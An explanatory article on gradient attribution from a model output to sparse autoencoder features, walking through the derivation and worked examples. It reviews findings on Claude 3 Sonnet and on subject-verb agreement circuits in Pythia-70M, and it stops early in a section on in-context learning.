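# Gradient attribution from a target output to sparse autoencoder features

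## What is being scored and how the score is computed

Gradient attribution to sparse autoencoder features estimates which parts of a neural network's internal state contributed to one of its outputs. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what the internal parts of neural networks do, and researchers use it mostly on language models. They pick an output, reduce it to a single number, and estimate how much each of many learned units, called features, raised or lowered that number. They then rank the features in a list that is usually short enough for a person to read through.

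### The activation and its decomposition

A transformer language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model keeps a long vector of numbers, called the residual stream, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. The vector at any depth is therefore the sum of the token's starting embedding and the outputs of all the layers below (Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024, *SAGE*). An internal vector like this is called an activation, written x here.

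After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into logits, one number for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. The difference between two logits equals the difference between the corresponding log-probabilities, because the normalising term cancels, so it is a convenient target (the single number whose gradient one takes). Nanda's *Attribution Patching* works through a standard example, the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to". The target is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Any part of the model that only predicts that some name comes next should raise both logits about equally, and the subtraction removes that shared effect. Logits also suit a linear method better than probabilities do. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching*, most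 effects of editing a model's internals add up linearly in logits, while probabilities depend on logits exponentially.

Single coordinates of an activation are poor units of explanation. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The paper proposes that the cause is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space. This works as long as few concepts are present at once. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that tries to recover those directions. Its encoder multiplies the activation by a weight matrix, adds a bias and sets negative results to zero, which yields one activation fᵢ per feature. Its decoder multiplies each feature's decoder direction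 vᵢ by fᵢ and sums the results to reconstruct the original vector. Training penalises the squared distance between the original vector and the reconstruction, and also the sum of the feature activations. The second penalty pushes most features to exactly zero on any given token.

The reconstruction is never perfect. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, keep the leftover part in the equation:

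x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₙvₙ + b + ε

Here b is a bias that is the same for every input, and ε is the error term, the activation minus the SAE's reconstruction of it. The equation is exact however bad the SAE is, because ε contains whatever the reconstruction misses. An attribution that covers the whole activation must therefore score ε as well as the features.

### Why a dictionary needs an estimate

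The features an SAE has learned make up its dictionary, which is too large for anyone to read through for every prompt. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 features. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Anthropic's production model Claude 3 Sonnet, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features.

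Ablating a feature is the direct way to find out what it does. Bricken and colleagues ran the model up to the chosen layer, computed the feature activations, subtracted fᵢvᵢ from the layer's activation and ran the rest of the model. The feature's effect is the resulting change in the output. Because they subtracted from the original activation rather than the SAE's reconstruction, the error term was unchanged and only the chosen feature's contribution was removed. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, similarly replaced a feature's activation with its value on a second prompt. They added the difference between the two values, times the feature's direction, to the layer's activation, which also left the error unchanged.

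Ablation takes a lot of compute because each ablation requires its own forward pass, a full run of the model from input to output. Sparsity greatly reduces the number of passes, since setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing and one can skip it. In the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. But Templeton and colleagues still needed one forward pass for every active feature at every position, which could mean close to 30,000 passes for a prompt of 100 tokens, and thousands of times as many for a study over thousands of such prompts.

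Attribution replaces all of these runs with one forward pass and one backward pass, which computes the gradients. Nanda estimates that a backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so the two together take roughly as much as three forward passes, regardless of the number of features. Attribution also requires one dot product per active feature, which adds little compute by comparison.

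### Deriving the score

Write m for the target, and treat it as a function of x alone, the activation at one layer and one token, with the prompt held fixed. The backward pass gives the gradient g, a vector as long as x. Each entry of g is the rate at which m changes when the matching coordinate of x changes. For a small shift δ in the activation, the first-order Taylor expansion predicts

m(x + δ) ≈ m(x) + g·δ

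where the dot product g·δ multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results.

Now move feature i from its actual activation fᵢ to some baseline value fᵢ′ and leave every other term of the decomposition alone. The activation shifts by δ = (fᵢ′ − fᵢ)vᵢ, and the predicted change in the target is (fᵢ′ − fᵢ)(g·vᵢ). The attribution is this predicted change with its sign reversed:

attribution of feature i = (fᵢ − fᵢ′)(g·vᵢ)

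With a baseline of zero, the score simplifies to fᵢ(g·vᵢ), the form that Templeton and colleagues use. The same calculation for the error term ε, also with a baseline of zero, gives g·ε.

The score is the product of two factors, so a feature scores highly only if its activation differs from its baseline value and the target responds to its decoder direction. Even the most active feature on the prompt can score zero if its decoder direction is orthogonal to the gradient. The expansion keeps only the first-order term, so the score is exact only where the target responds linearly to the edit. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction.

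Marks and colleagues describe two ways to compute these gradients. The simple way is to run the model unmodified, save the gradient g at the layer of interest and take its dot product with each decoder direction vᵢ. By the chain rule, g·vᵢ is exactly the derivative of the target with respect to fᵢ. The other way, which they used, is to insert the decomposition into the model, so that the software treats fᵢ and ε as steps in the computation and returns their gradients directly. If the software computes the error as x minus the reconstruction, however, the reconstruction enters the sum twice with opposite signs, and every feature's gradient cancels to zero. Marks and colleagues avoid this by treating the error as a constant on the backward pass. This cuts off part of the gradient to earlier layers, so they manually copy the full gradient across the SAE. For a single layer, the simple way gives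 the same scores and is less error-prone.

### Baseline values and the sign

The choice of fᵢ′ determines what the score estimates. With a zero baseline, the score estimates how much the target would fall if the feature were absent. This requires only one prompt, and inactive features score zero. The drawback is that the scores don't separate the different parts of the task. Nanda found a similar problem when he tried a zero baseline on attention patterns, the weights with which a model moves information between tokens. On the John and Mary prompt, the scores seemed to pick up both the parts of the model that establish that a name should come next and the parts that choose between the two names.

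A second prompt removes much of that. If the second prompt reads "Mary gave the bag to" where the original reads "John gave the bag to", a feature that represents "a name comes next" should have about the same activation on both. Its difference from the baseline is then near zero, and so is its attribution. This leaves the features that differ between the prompts. However, someone has to write the second prompt, and its tokens should line up with the first prompt's position by position. The method also needs a second forward pass, which adds little computation.

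With the mean baseline, fᵢ′ is the feature's average activation over some body of text, so the score estimates the effect of the feature's departure from its usual level. This baseline requires no matched prompt. Any feature that ever fires has an average above zero, so a feature that is silent on the present prompt can still receive a score for being lower than usual. With a matched-prompt baseline, a feature that fires only on the second prompt can also receive a score. Exact ablation would then have to cover far more than the few hundred active features per token, so using gradients saves more computation.

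Papers differ on the sign of the score. Here, the attribution equals minus the predicted change in the target under ablation, so a positive score means that removing the feature should lower the target. Marks and colleagues score the change itself (the target after the edit minus the target before), which has the opposite sign. Nanda copies values from the original ("clean") prompt into the run on the altered ("corrupted") prompt, and takes the gradient on the corrupted run. A positive score then means that the clean value pushes the output towards the clean answer. This is similar to what a positive score means here, but the two methods may give different numbers because they take the gradient on different prompts.

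The meaning of an attribution's sign also depends on the target. If the target is a logit, a positive attribution indicates that the feature made the token more likely. If the target is the log-loss of a completion, a positive attribution indicates that the feature made the completion less likely, because log-loss rises as the completion's probability falls.

### A worked example

Suppose the activation has two coordinates and the SAE has three features. The gradient is g = (2, −1), and the bias b and the baseline values are all zero. The activations, directions and error term are as follows.

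| Term | Activation | Direction (for the error, the vector ε) | Dot product with g | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 3 | (1, 0) | 2 | 6 |
| Feature 2 | 1 | (0, 1) | −1 | −1 |
| Feature 3 | 2 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Error term | n/a | (0.5, −1) | 2 | 2 |

For feature 3, the dot product is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, and multiplying it by the activation of 2 gives a score of 0.8. Feature 2 has a negative score, so removing it should raise the target by 1.

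The four attributions add up to 7.8. The terms of the decomposition sum to x = (4.7, 1.6), so g·x is 2 × 4.7 − 1.6, which is also 7.8. The two totals must match because the decomposition is exact and the dot product is linear. When the bias is not zero, the scores sum to g·(x − b) instead. The total is the predicted fall in the target if the whole activation went to zero, not the value of the target, which could be anything.

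Ranking by activation orders the features 1, 3, 2. Ranking by the size of the attribution orders them 1, 2, 3. Feature 3 is twice as active as feature 2, but it ranks lower by attribution because the target hardly responds to its direction. The error term has a score of 2, which is larger than the score of feature 2 or feature 3. It makes up about 5 percent of the squared length of x but about a quarter of the total attribution, so a list of only features would leave out the second-largest item.

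Changing the baseline also changes the scores, even with the same gradient and SAE. Suppose the baseline is a second prompt on which the three features have activations 3, 0 and 4. Feature 1, which had the highest score, drops from 6 to 0 because it is equally active on both prompts. Feature 2's score stays at −1. Feature 3's score goes from 0.8 to (2 − 4) × 0.4 = −0.8 because the feature is now less active than its baseline.

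Scores for the same feature at different tokens can be summed to estimate the effect of removing it everywhere in the prompt. Scores from different layers should not be added, as Nanda points out. An activation in layer 8 partly depends on one in layer 7, so adding their scores would count some of the same influence twice.

### Where the method came from

This calculation predates SAEs. Gradient times input, a saliency method for image classifiers, multiplies each input value, such as a pixel's brightness, by the gradient of the class score with respect to that value. With a zero baseline, the score above is the same product, with a feature's activation in place of the pixel value. Integrated gradients, a 2017 refinement, averages the gradient at several points instead of taking it at one. Nanda also points to *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, an article that used attribution to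 study hidden activations in their own right.

The other ancestor is activation patching, in which a researcher copies one internal value from a run on one prompt into a run on another and measures how the output changes. The earliest case Nanda knew of was a study of gender bias, which compared how a model continued "The nurse washed" and "The doctor washed" and swapped single components between the two runs. Each swap requires a forward pass, as ablation does. Nanda began work on a gradient shortcut, which he called attribution patching, while at Anthropic. He later wrote it up in his own time, in a post that later papers date to 2022 or 2023. He said he had not come across earlier work that used gradients specifically to approximate the small, controlled changes of patching. He estimated that for GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, scoring every attention head (a component that moves information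 between tokens) at every position of a 100-token prompt would be about 30,000 times faster with attribution patching than with activation patching.

He proposed the shortcut as a way to generate hypotheses, for instance by taking the highest-scoring components and then actually patching them. In that use, a false alarm does little harm because patching will catch it, but an important component with a low score may never be checked. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) later recommended the same two-step use and identified two classes of failure that produce such misses.

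Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, tested the estimate systematically on edges, the connections between a model's attention heads and its other components. They kept the edges with the largest absolute scores and compared them with circuits, the sets of connections that carry out a given task, which earlier researchers had worked out for three tasks in small models. The gradient method recovered these circuits better overall than ACDC, an automated procedure built on real patching, although one version of ACDC did better on one of the three tasks. Repeating activation patching for every edge would have taken too much compute for them to run on the two tasks that used GPT-2 small, which was already a tiny model by 2023 standards. The test is limited because circuits found by people are imperfect, as Syed and colleagues acknowledge,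 and because an edge between two components is much coarser than an SAE feature.

In 2024, Marks and colleagues extended gradient attribution to SAE features, scoring them together with error terms in a small open model. They used a second prompt as the baseline when they had one and zero otherwise. That year, Templeton and colleagues applied the zero-baseline version to Claude 3 Sonnet, using dictionaries with millions of features.

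## Choosing between two next words in Claude 3 Sonnet

In a May 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues examined whether features could reveal the steps between a question and its answer. If a model has to work out one fact to reach another, the first fact might appear as an active feature partway through the layers. They tested this idea on a few unfinished sentences, each with an expected next word, and presented the results as a proof of concept.

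### The target

For each sentence, they took the logit of the expected next token and subtracted either the logit of one specific alternative, which they call the baseline token, or the average logit over the whole vocabulary. The baseline token is part of the target and is unrelated to a feature's baseline value, which is zero throughout this study. They then took the gradient of this difference at the middle layer and used it to score each active feature separately at each token position.

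Subtracting the average logit only removes shifts that don't affect the output, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. A feature that favours city names over all other words would still score highly. Subtracting the baseline token's logit should cancel most of that feature's score if the baseline is also a city, just as it cancels the shared expectation of a name in the John and Mary example.

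Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (March 2024) reports preliminary results from an earlier trial of the same score on an 18-layer model. The prompt was "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", and the target was the logit of "basketball" minus the logit of "golf". The researchers subtracted the "golf" logit to avoid features that promote sports in general. They scored the features at the token "Jordan" in layer 9, and one scored clearly higher than the rest. It fired most strongly on texts with words like "layup" and "point guard". Prompts about Babe Ruth and Serena Williams gave similar results for baseball and tennis.

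The trial also unexpectedly found that several features that respond to the ends of names, such as "Judas Priest", had sizeable scores for Jordan and Ruth but not for Williams. The researchers guessed that the model associates tennis with the first name "Serena" alone, but associates the other two athletes' sports with their full names. To test this, they changed the surnames of a handful of athletes to "Smith". The model's predictions stayed the same in exactly the cases where the "Judas Priest" feature had scored low on the original sentence. This is better evidence than a plausible label, because the scores matched the effect of editing the text. The test covered very few names, though, and Anthropic asked readers to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

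### How John feels

The simpler of the two main examples in the Sonnet study uses the prompt `John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels`. The target is the logit of "sad" minus the logit of "happy". All the features Templeton and colleagues name in this example and the next come from the smallest of their three dictionaries.

Attribution and ablation rank the same two features highest. One fires when someone expresses a need for time alone, and it is active from the word "alone" onwards. The other fires on expressions of sadness, crying and grief, and it is active on "John feels", although the prompt never mentions sadness. So by the middle layer, the model already represents an emotion it inferred from what John said.

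Templeton and colleagues conclude from the pair that the model has only partly determined the emotion by the middle layer, and that later layers still use what John said. The design of the ablation supports this because both features are in the same layer, so setting one to zero doesn't change the other's activation there. Any effect the "alone" feature has on the output must therefore pass through later layers without going through the middle-layer sadness feature.

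Ranking by average activation gives a less useful list. Several of the most active features fire on the marker that opens the text. Excluding those, the top feature is the same as by attribution, but the next two respond to the "be" in "want to be" and to the word "alone". These two reflect the wording of the prompt and don't explain why the model would go on to write "sad".

### The capital of Kobe Bryant's state

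The longer example is "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". The answer is Sacramento, because Bryant played for the Los Angeles Lakers, Los Angeles is in California, and California's capital is Sacramento. The prompt doesn't name the team, city, or state, so finding the answer takes several steps. Templeton and colleagues chose "Albany", the capital of New York, as the baseline token because it was Sonnet's most likely alternative among single-token capitals.

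The five features with the largest ablation effects respond to:

- Kobe Bryant
- California, most strongly on text that comes after the state's name
- capitals
- Los Angeles, including phone numbers with the city's area codes
- the Los Angeles Lakers

Attribution selects the same five features in a different order. Together they cover the subject of the question, the kind of answer required and the intermediate facts.

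The capitals feature is a slightly odd member of the list because Sacramento and Albany are both state capitals, so the subtraction should cancel most of its effect. It probably works in combination with the California feature. Once the model represents California, a stronger signal for "capital" should raise Sacramento more than Albany. If so, removing either feature would undo much of the same effect, and their scores aren't separate shares of the answer.

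These features would have been hard to find from their activations alone. The Lakers feature ranks 70th by activation, the California feature 97th, and the feature that responds to Los Angeles area codes 162nd, but all three rank in the top five by attribution. Eight of the ten features with the highest attributions are also among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with only three of the ten most active features.

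A feature might also score well just because it is related to Kobe Bryant, whatever the question. To check for this, Templeton and colleagues used a second prompt about the biggest rival of Bryant's team. The expected next token is "Boston", the start of "Boston Celtics". The Kobe Bryant and Lakers features again have the largest ablation effects, followed by features for sports rivalries, enemies and competitors. The California and Los Angeles features now have little effect, as expected, since the answer doesn't depend on the state or city.

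The control is good evidence that the effects depend on the question, but Templeton and colleagues don't report how active the California and Los Angeles features were on the rival prompt. If the features were active but had no effect, the method separated what the model represents from what it used. Activation alone would have been enough to rule them out if they were inactive. The results they give for this prompt are also ablation effects, so the control tests attribution only to the extent that attribution and ablation agree.

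### How closely attribution matched ablation

They checked this agreement on the John and capital prompts. In their other work they often used attribution to choose which features to ablate, but here they ablated every active feature at every position, so the comparison includes features that attribution would have filtered out. On prompts this short, that takes at most a few thousand forward passes.

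Ablation effects had a correlation of about 0.81 with attributions and 0.12 with activations. Squaring these figures shows that a straight-line fit would account for roughly two-thirds of the variation in ablation effects using attribution, and between 1 and 2 percent using activation. Templeton and colleagues take this as confirmation that attribution is an efficient substitute for ablation, as Syed and colleagues had found for connections between components.

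A correlation doesn't show that the scores have the right size. If every attribution were twice the true effect, the correlation would still be 1. A few features with very large effects can also largely determine the correlation when most of the others are close to zero. The top-ten overlap is more informative for someone who wants a shortlist. On the capital prompt, the ten features with the highest attributions omitted two of the ten that mattered most. For a closer approximation, Templeton and colleagues suggest the corrected method of Kramár and colleagues, which adjusts for cases where attention patterns are saturated.

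The comparison also covers only two short prompts at one layer of one model, and the researchers had picked both prompts as good illustrations. It gives no estimate of how well attribution works on an ordinary sentence.

### What changes with the baseline token and the layer

Templeton and colleagues describe the capital prompt as "somewhat cherry-picked". With other baseline tokens, both attribution and ablation could identify features less obviously connected to the answer, broadly related to trivia questions or geographical locations. The researchers suspect that these features steer the model towards naming a city rather than continuing the sentence another way, such as by saying that the capital of the state is the capital of the state.

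On that reading, the generic features are a real part of how the model produces "Sacramento". Using "Albany" as the baseline cancels them out because they would raise its logit too. With a baseline token that isn't a city, they would remain and could push the California and Lakers features down the list. The chain from player to team to state therefore explains only why the model favors "Sacramento" over "Albany". Checking with ablation doesn't help, because it measures effects on the same target. The paper also used "cannot" as a target to look for features behind Sonnet's refusals, and the general problem of choosing a target applies there too.

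The choice of layer also matters. On some other prompts, the features that attribution and ablation identified mostly represented the prompt's words or the next word, with nothing interesting in between. Templeton and colleagues suspect that in those cases most of the relevant computation happens before or after the middle layer. They chose the residual stream at this layer partly because they expected to find abstract features there, and partly because the residual stream is a smaller vector than the hidden layer inside the model's feedforward blocks, so an SAE takes less compute to train and run. They mention preliminary results in which SAEs at earlier or later layers revealed intermediate steps of other computations, but the paper gives no details.

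A list without intermediate features is hard to interpret because the model may have reached the answer in one step, or it may have taken several steps at a different depth. Templeton and colleagues describe a related difficulty, cross-layer superposition, in which the model spreads a concept over many layers. Because the residual stream is a running sum, an SAE trained on it can capture the parts of the concept that earlier layers have written, but not the parts that later layers add. Templeton and colleagues think such features remain impossible to interpret properly.

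### What the labels and the dictionary leave out

The explanation involving Bryant also depends on the features representing what their labels suggest. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique of the paper, objects to naming features after the texts that activate them most strongly. Its example is the paper's Golden Gate Bridge feature. By Anthropic's own relevance ratings, the typical text that activates this feature is unrelated to the bridge. The label fits only at very high activations, which make up under 10 percent of cases by the commentary's estimate from a graph.

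The commentary doesn't discuss the attribution experiment, but its objection is relevant to it. Labels are least reliable at weak activations, and the Lakers, California and Los Angeles features were impressive finds because they were far from the most active on the prompt. Their rank doesn't show that they were weakly active, since a feature ranked 97th within a prompt could still have been close to its own usual maximum, and the paper doesn't report whether it was. On the rival prompt, where the question was about the team, the Lakers feature kept its effect and the California feature didn't, which gives the labels some support.

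Templeton and colleagues have more varied evidence for another feature, which fires on the name of a function in computer code when the function adds numbers, but not when a function of the same name multiplies them. It also fires when a function adds by calling another function. When they asked the model to execute code containing an addition function, this feature was among the ten with the highest attributions. They then forced it to be active on code with no addition, and the model responded as if it had been asked to add. Attribution was one of several checks on a feature they had already described, and the checks agreed. They report no such steering test for the features on the Bryant prompt.

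Attribution can also only rank features that the dictionary contains. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 percent of them, even in the dictionary with 34 million features. Whether a concept gets its own feature depends closely on how often it occurs in the training text. Kobe Bryant and the Lakers occur very often, but the same question about an obscure player might give a far less readable list, even if the model worked out the answer in the same way. Its information about that player would be spread over several broader features or left in the error term. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in Sonnet's activations, but the rankings for both prompts contain only features, so they don't show how much the error term contributed to either answer.

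## Subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M

The rankings for Claude 3 Sonnet covered one layer and contained only features. Marks and colleagues ranked features from every layer of a model together with the error terms, then tested whether the top-ranked items were enough to reproduce the model's behaviour. They used Pythia-70M, an open language model with six layers and about 70 million parameters, which is small enough to allow exact checks and an estimate that takes more computation than a single gradient. They studied subject-verb agreement, the rule by which "the teacher" takes "is" and "the teachers" takes "are".

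### Prompts, target and dictionaries

Each item in the dataset is a pair of prompts that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". The target for this pair is log P("are") − log P("is"). Each feature's baseline is its activation on the second prompt rather than zero.

The pairs come in four sentence structures. In two of them, other words separate the subject from its verb, so a verb that agrees with the nearest noun can be wrong.

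| Structure | Prompt and correct verb | Second prompt and correct verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents (are) | The parent (is) |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers (like) | The athlete that the manager (likes) |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like (does) | The athletes that the managers like (do) |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars (have) | The secretary near the cars (has) |

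Marks and colleagues trained one SAE on the token embeddings and, in each layer, separate SAEs on the attention output, the output of the feedforward block (the MLP) and the residual stream. Each of the 19 SAEs has 32,768 features, for a total of about 620,000. A node in their analysis is one feature, or one error term, at one token position.

### The indirect effect and integrated gradients

They call the prompt under study the clean input and its partner the patch input. The indirect effect of a feature is the change in the target when one runs the model on the clean input but sets that feature to its value on the patch input:

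IE = m(clean input, with fᵢ set to fᵢ′) − m(clean input)

The term "indirect effect" comes from causal analysis, where it means the part of a cause's effect that travels through one intermediate. Suppose the clean input is "The teacher" and the feature activates on plural nouns. The feature is inactive on this input and active on "The teachers", so setting it to its patch value should push the model towards "are" and give a positive indirect effect. Attribution estimates the same quantity with the sign reversed.

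A single gradient describes the slope of the target at the feature's actual value. Using it for the whole move to the baseline value assumes that the slope stays constant along the way. Integrated gradients drops this assumption by measuring the slope at several points and taking the average. Marks and colleagues use N = 10 points:

IE ≈ (fᵢ′ − fᵢ) × (1/N) × Σ ∂m/∂fᵢ, with the slope taken at fᵢ′ + (k/N)(fᵢ − fᵢ′) for k = 0, 1, …, N − 1

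The points start at the baseline value and stop one step short of the actual value. As the number of points grows, the estimate approaches the exact effect of moving that feature alone. The formula in *Sparse Feature Circuits* omits the division by N. Read literally, it would make every score ten times too large, which wouldn't change the ranking but would make any comparison with exact effects wrong. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes the division.

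The extra points can make the score more accurate when the target levels off. Suppose the target rises one for one with a feature's activation up to 1.1 and is flat beyond that, the actual activation is 2, and the baseline is 0. Removing the feature would lower the target by 1.1, but the slope at 2 is zero, so a single gradient gives a score of zero. The ten points lie at 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 1.8. The slope is 1 at six of them and 0 at the other four, so the average slope is 0.6. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1.2, close to the true fall of 1.1.

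This accuracy requires more computation. Features that don't depend on each other, such as those in a single dictionary, can share the same passes, but a feature in layer 1 and one in layer 4 can't, because changing the earlier one changes the later one. The extra computation therefore grows with the number of points and the number of successive stages in the model. Marks and colleagues accept this because their model is small.

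### Splicing the dictionaries into the model

Marks and colleagues insert the dictionaries into the forward pass, where the features' gradients cancel unless the software treats the error as a constant. Here x_in is the vector that arrives from earlier layers, x_out is the vector that later layers receive, and x̂ is the reconstruction. The error is ε = x_in − x̂, so x_out = x̂ + ε numerically equals x_in and the model's output doesn't change.

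The gradients do change. Since x̂ is the sum of the fᵢvᵢ plus a bias, its derivative with respect to fᵢ is vᵢ, and

∂x_out/∂fᵢ = ∂x̂/∂fᵢ + ∂(x_in − x̂)/∂fᵢ = vᵢ − vᵢ = 0

The zero is a correct answer to an unhelpful question. If the error always makes up the difference between x_in and the reconstruction, raising a feature lowers the error by the same amount, and the later layers receive the same vector as before. The indirect effect asks what happens when the feature changes and the error stays put. Treating the error as a constant, with an operation called a stop-gradient, imposes that condition:

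x_out = x̂ + stopgrad(x_in − x̂), so ∂x_out/∂fᵢ = vᵢ and ∂m/∂fᵢ = g·vᵢ

Here g is the gradient of the target with respect to x_out, and the result is the same dot product as before.

However, the stop-gradient also blocks the direct route from x_out back to x_in, so the backward pass can reach earlier layers only through the SAE's own decoder and encoder. If eᵢ is the encoder's weight vector for feature i, the gradient that arrives at x_in is the sum of (g·vᵢ)eᵢ over the active features. It should be g, because x_out and x_in are the same vector. The difference can be large. In the residual-stream dictionaries of Pythia-70M, between 54 and 108 features are active on an average token, so this route can transmit at most about that many of the activation's 512 dimensions. Marks and colleagues fix this with a pass-through gradient, which overwrites the gradient at x_in with g. Without it, part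 of the gradient would be lost at every dictionary it crossed, and the scores in the earliest layers would be the most distorted.

### Combining scores across tokens and examples

The scores from different pairs of prompts can be combined in two ways. In the agreement data, all sentences of one structure follow the same template, so the subject is always at the same position. Marks and colleagues therefore keep positions separate and average each node's score over the examples. A feature that matters at both the subject and the end of the clause appears as two nodes. In ordinary text, positions don't correspond across passages, so Marks and colleagues add up a feature's scores over all positions in each example and then average over examples, which makes each feature appear only once.

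Summing a feature's effects across token positions, rather than keeping positions separate, can change the ranking. Suppose feature A has an effect of 0.4 at one token and none elsewhere, while feature B has an effect of 0.15 at each of four tokens. A ranks first when positions are kept separate, but B ranks first after summing because its total is 0.6. A feature with effects of 0.5 at one token and −0.5 at another accounts for two of the strongest nodes when positions are kept separate, but scores zero after summing. Summing also favours features that stay active over long stretches of text.

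Averaging over examples can also hide effects, depending on how the target is defined. If the target is always "are" minus "is", switching from a singular to a plural subject raises it, and the reverse switch lowers it. The effects of a working plural detector would then cancel when averaged over a dataset with both kinds of pair. Marks and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the verb that fits the clean input from the verb that fits the patch input, so the detector's effect has the same sign in both directions.

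### Accuracy against exact effects

Marks and colleagues checked the estimates by computing exact indirect effects on 30 inputs from the relative-clause dataset, changing one node at a time and rerunning the model. Single-gradient scores were mostly close to the exact values for both features and error terms, but they were too small for the MLP in layer 0 and the residual stream in the early layers. Integrated gradients improved these estimates considerably, so the researchers used it for the agreement circuits.

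The check covers one of the four sentence structures in one small model. It examines nodes one by one, so it can't show whether a group of top-scoring nodes together accounts for the behaviour.

### How much of the behaviour the top nodes explain

For that question they use a measure called faithfulness. They take a circuit C, here all the nodes whose absolute score exceeds some threshold, and set every node outside it to its average value over the dataset at that token position. The model can then still tell from the averages that it is dealing with an agreement task, but it learns the number of this particular subject only through the circuit. They compare the target with two reference points on held-out prompts:

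faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(M) is the target's average value in the unmodified model, and m(∅) is its average value when every node is set to that node's mean. A circuit that fully reproduces the behaviour scores 1, and one that does no better than setting every node to its mean scores 0. The ablations start at layer 2 because nodes in the first layers mostly respond to specific words, and the held-out sentences contain different words.

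Fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance. When Marks and colleagues repeated the analysis with neurons instead of features, about 1,500 neurons were needed to explain half. They acknowledge that this comparison favors features, because a feature circuit can include error terms. A single error node preserves a whole 512-dimensional vector, while the coordinates in a neuron circuit must be selected one at a time. Removing the residual-stream error nodes severely disrupts the model, and *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* reports the same result for relative-clause agreement in Gemma-2 2B, an open Google model.

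The reverse test avoids most of this difficulty. Marks and colleagues ablated the circuit and left everything else running, including all the error terms. Removing a few feature nodes eliminated the model's ability to do the task, whereas hundreds of neurons had to be removed for the same effect. The error terms may be necessary for agreement, but they weren't sufficient without the top features.

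### The relative-clause circuit and its score of 0.21

For sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", a fairly high threshold keeps the circuit to 86 nodes, few enough to label by hand. The circuit also includes estimated connections between the nodes, which form two routes from the subject to the verb. In the first, features in the embeddings and MLPs detect whether the main subject is singular or plural, and later features promote the matching verb forms in general. The second begins the same way, but features that recognise the start of a relative clause or prepositional phrase help carry the subject's number to the end of the clause, where the model must choose a verb.

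The circuit for agreement across a prepositional phrase shares over 85 percent of its features with this one, so Pythia-70M seems to process the two constructions similarly. The circuits for the two structures without intervening words are simpler, with noun-number detectors in the early layers feeding into features that promote singular or plural verbs.

The 86-node circuit has a faithfulness of only 0.21. Suppose the full model gives the correct verb a log-probability 3 higher than the incorrect one, odds of about 20 to 1, and the difference is zero when every node is at its mean. With this circuit alone, the difference would be 0.63, or odds slightly less than 2 to 1. The correct verb would still be more likely, but most of the difference in the full model comes from nodes the diagram leaves out. The account of two routes therefore describes the strongest parts of the mechanism, and other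 routes could exist among the many nodes with small scores.

The score may be low because agreement across a relative clause needs more nodes than the other three structures. The finding that fewer than 100 nodes explain most of the behaviour is for all four structures taken together. The 86 nodes also include features in the embeddings, which probably add nothing to a score based only on ablations from layer 2 onwards.

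A low score doesn't mean that the listed features are wrong. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024) applied the same method, with the same Pythia-70M dictionaries, to sentences that mislead the reader at first. For example, "After the politician signed the bill" can continue with a comma, which makes the bill the thing signed, or with "was", which makes it the subject of a new clause. The target was the difference in probability between the two continuations, with a zero baseline. A circuit of 65 features had a faithfulness of 3.48 for this structure, and a circuit of 155 features had a faithfulness of 0.20 for a related one. A value far above 1 means that the circuit alone produces a much stronger preference than the full model, presumably because the features that oppose that preference are missing.

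Hanna and Mueller treat both values as evidence that their circuits omit important features. They then tested the features they had labelled. For the sentences about the politician, they set the features that detect subjects to a high activation, switched off those that detect objects, and adjusted those that mark the end of a clause. This reversed the model's usual preference, while the same treatment of randomly chosen features had no effect. So a circuit can have a poor faithfulness score and still contain features that control the behaviour. To bring faithfulness close to 1, they needed many hundreds of features in Pythia-70M and more than 1,000 in Gemma-2 2B, far too many to label comfortably by hand.

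Marks and colleagues also asked machine learning researchers with an interest in AI safety to rate how interpretable the nodes were, from 0 to 100. The 30 features with the largest effects on relative-clause agreement averaged 62.3, compared with 52.8 for random features and 30.2 for the top neurons. The raters often labelled features by topic and missed grammatical patterns such as "plural nouns", which matters for a task about grammar.

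### In-context learning and larger models

The method needed several changes before it worked on a larger model and a harder task. In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) applied it to Gemma-1 2B, which has about 30 times as many parameters as Pythia-70M. They studied in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Given "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", the model should continue with "slow". Their tasks also included translation, verb tenses and facts about places.

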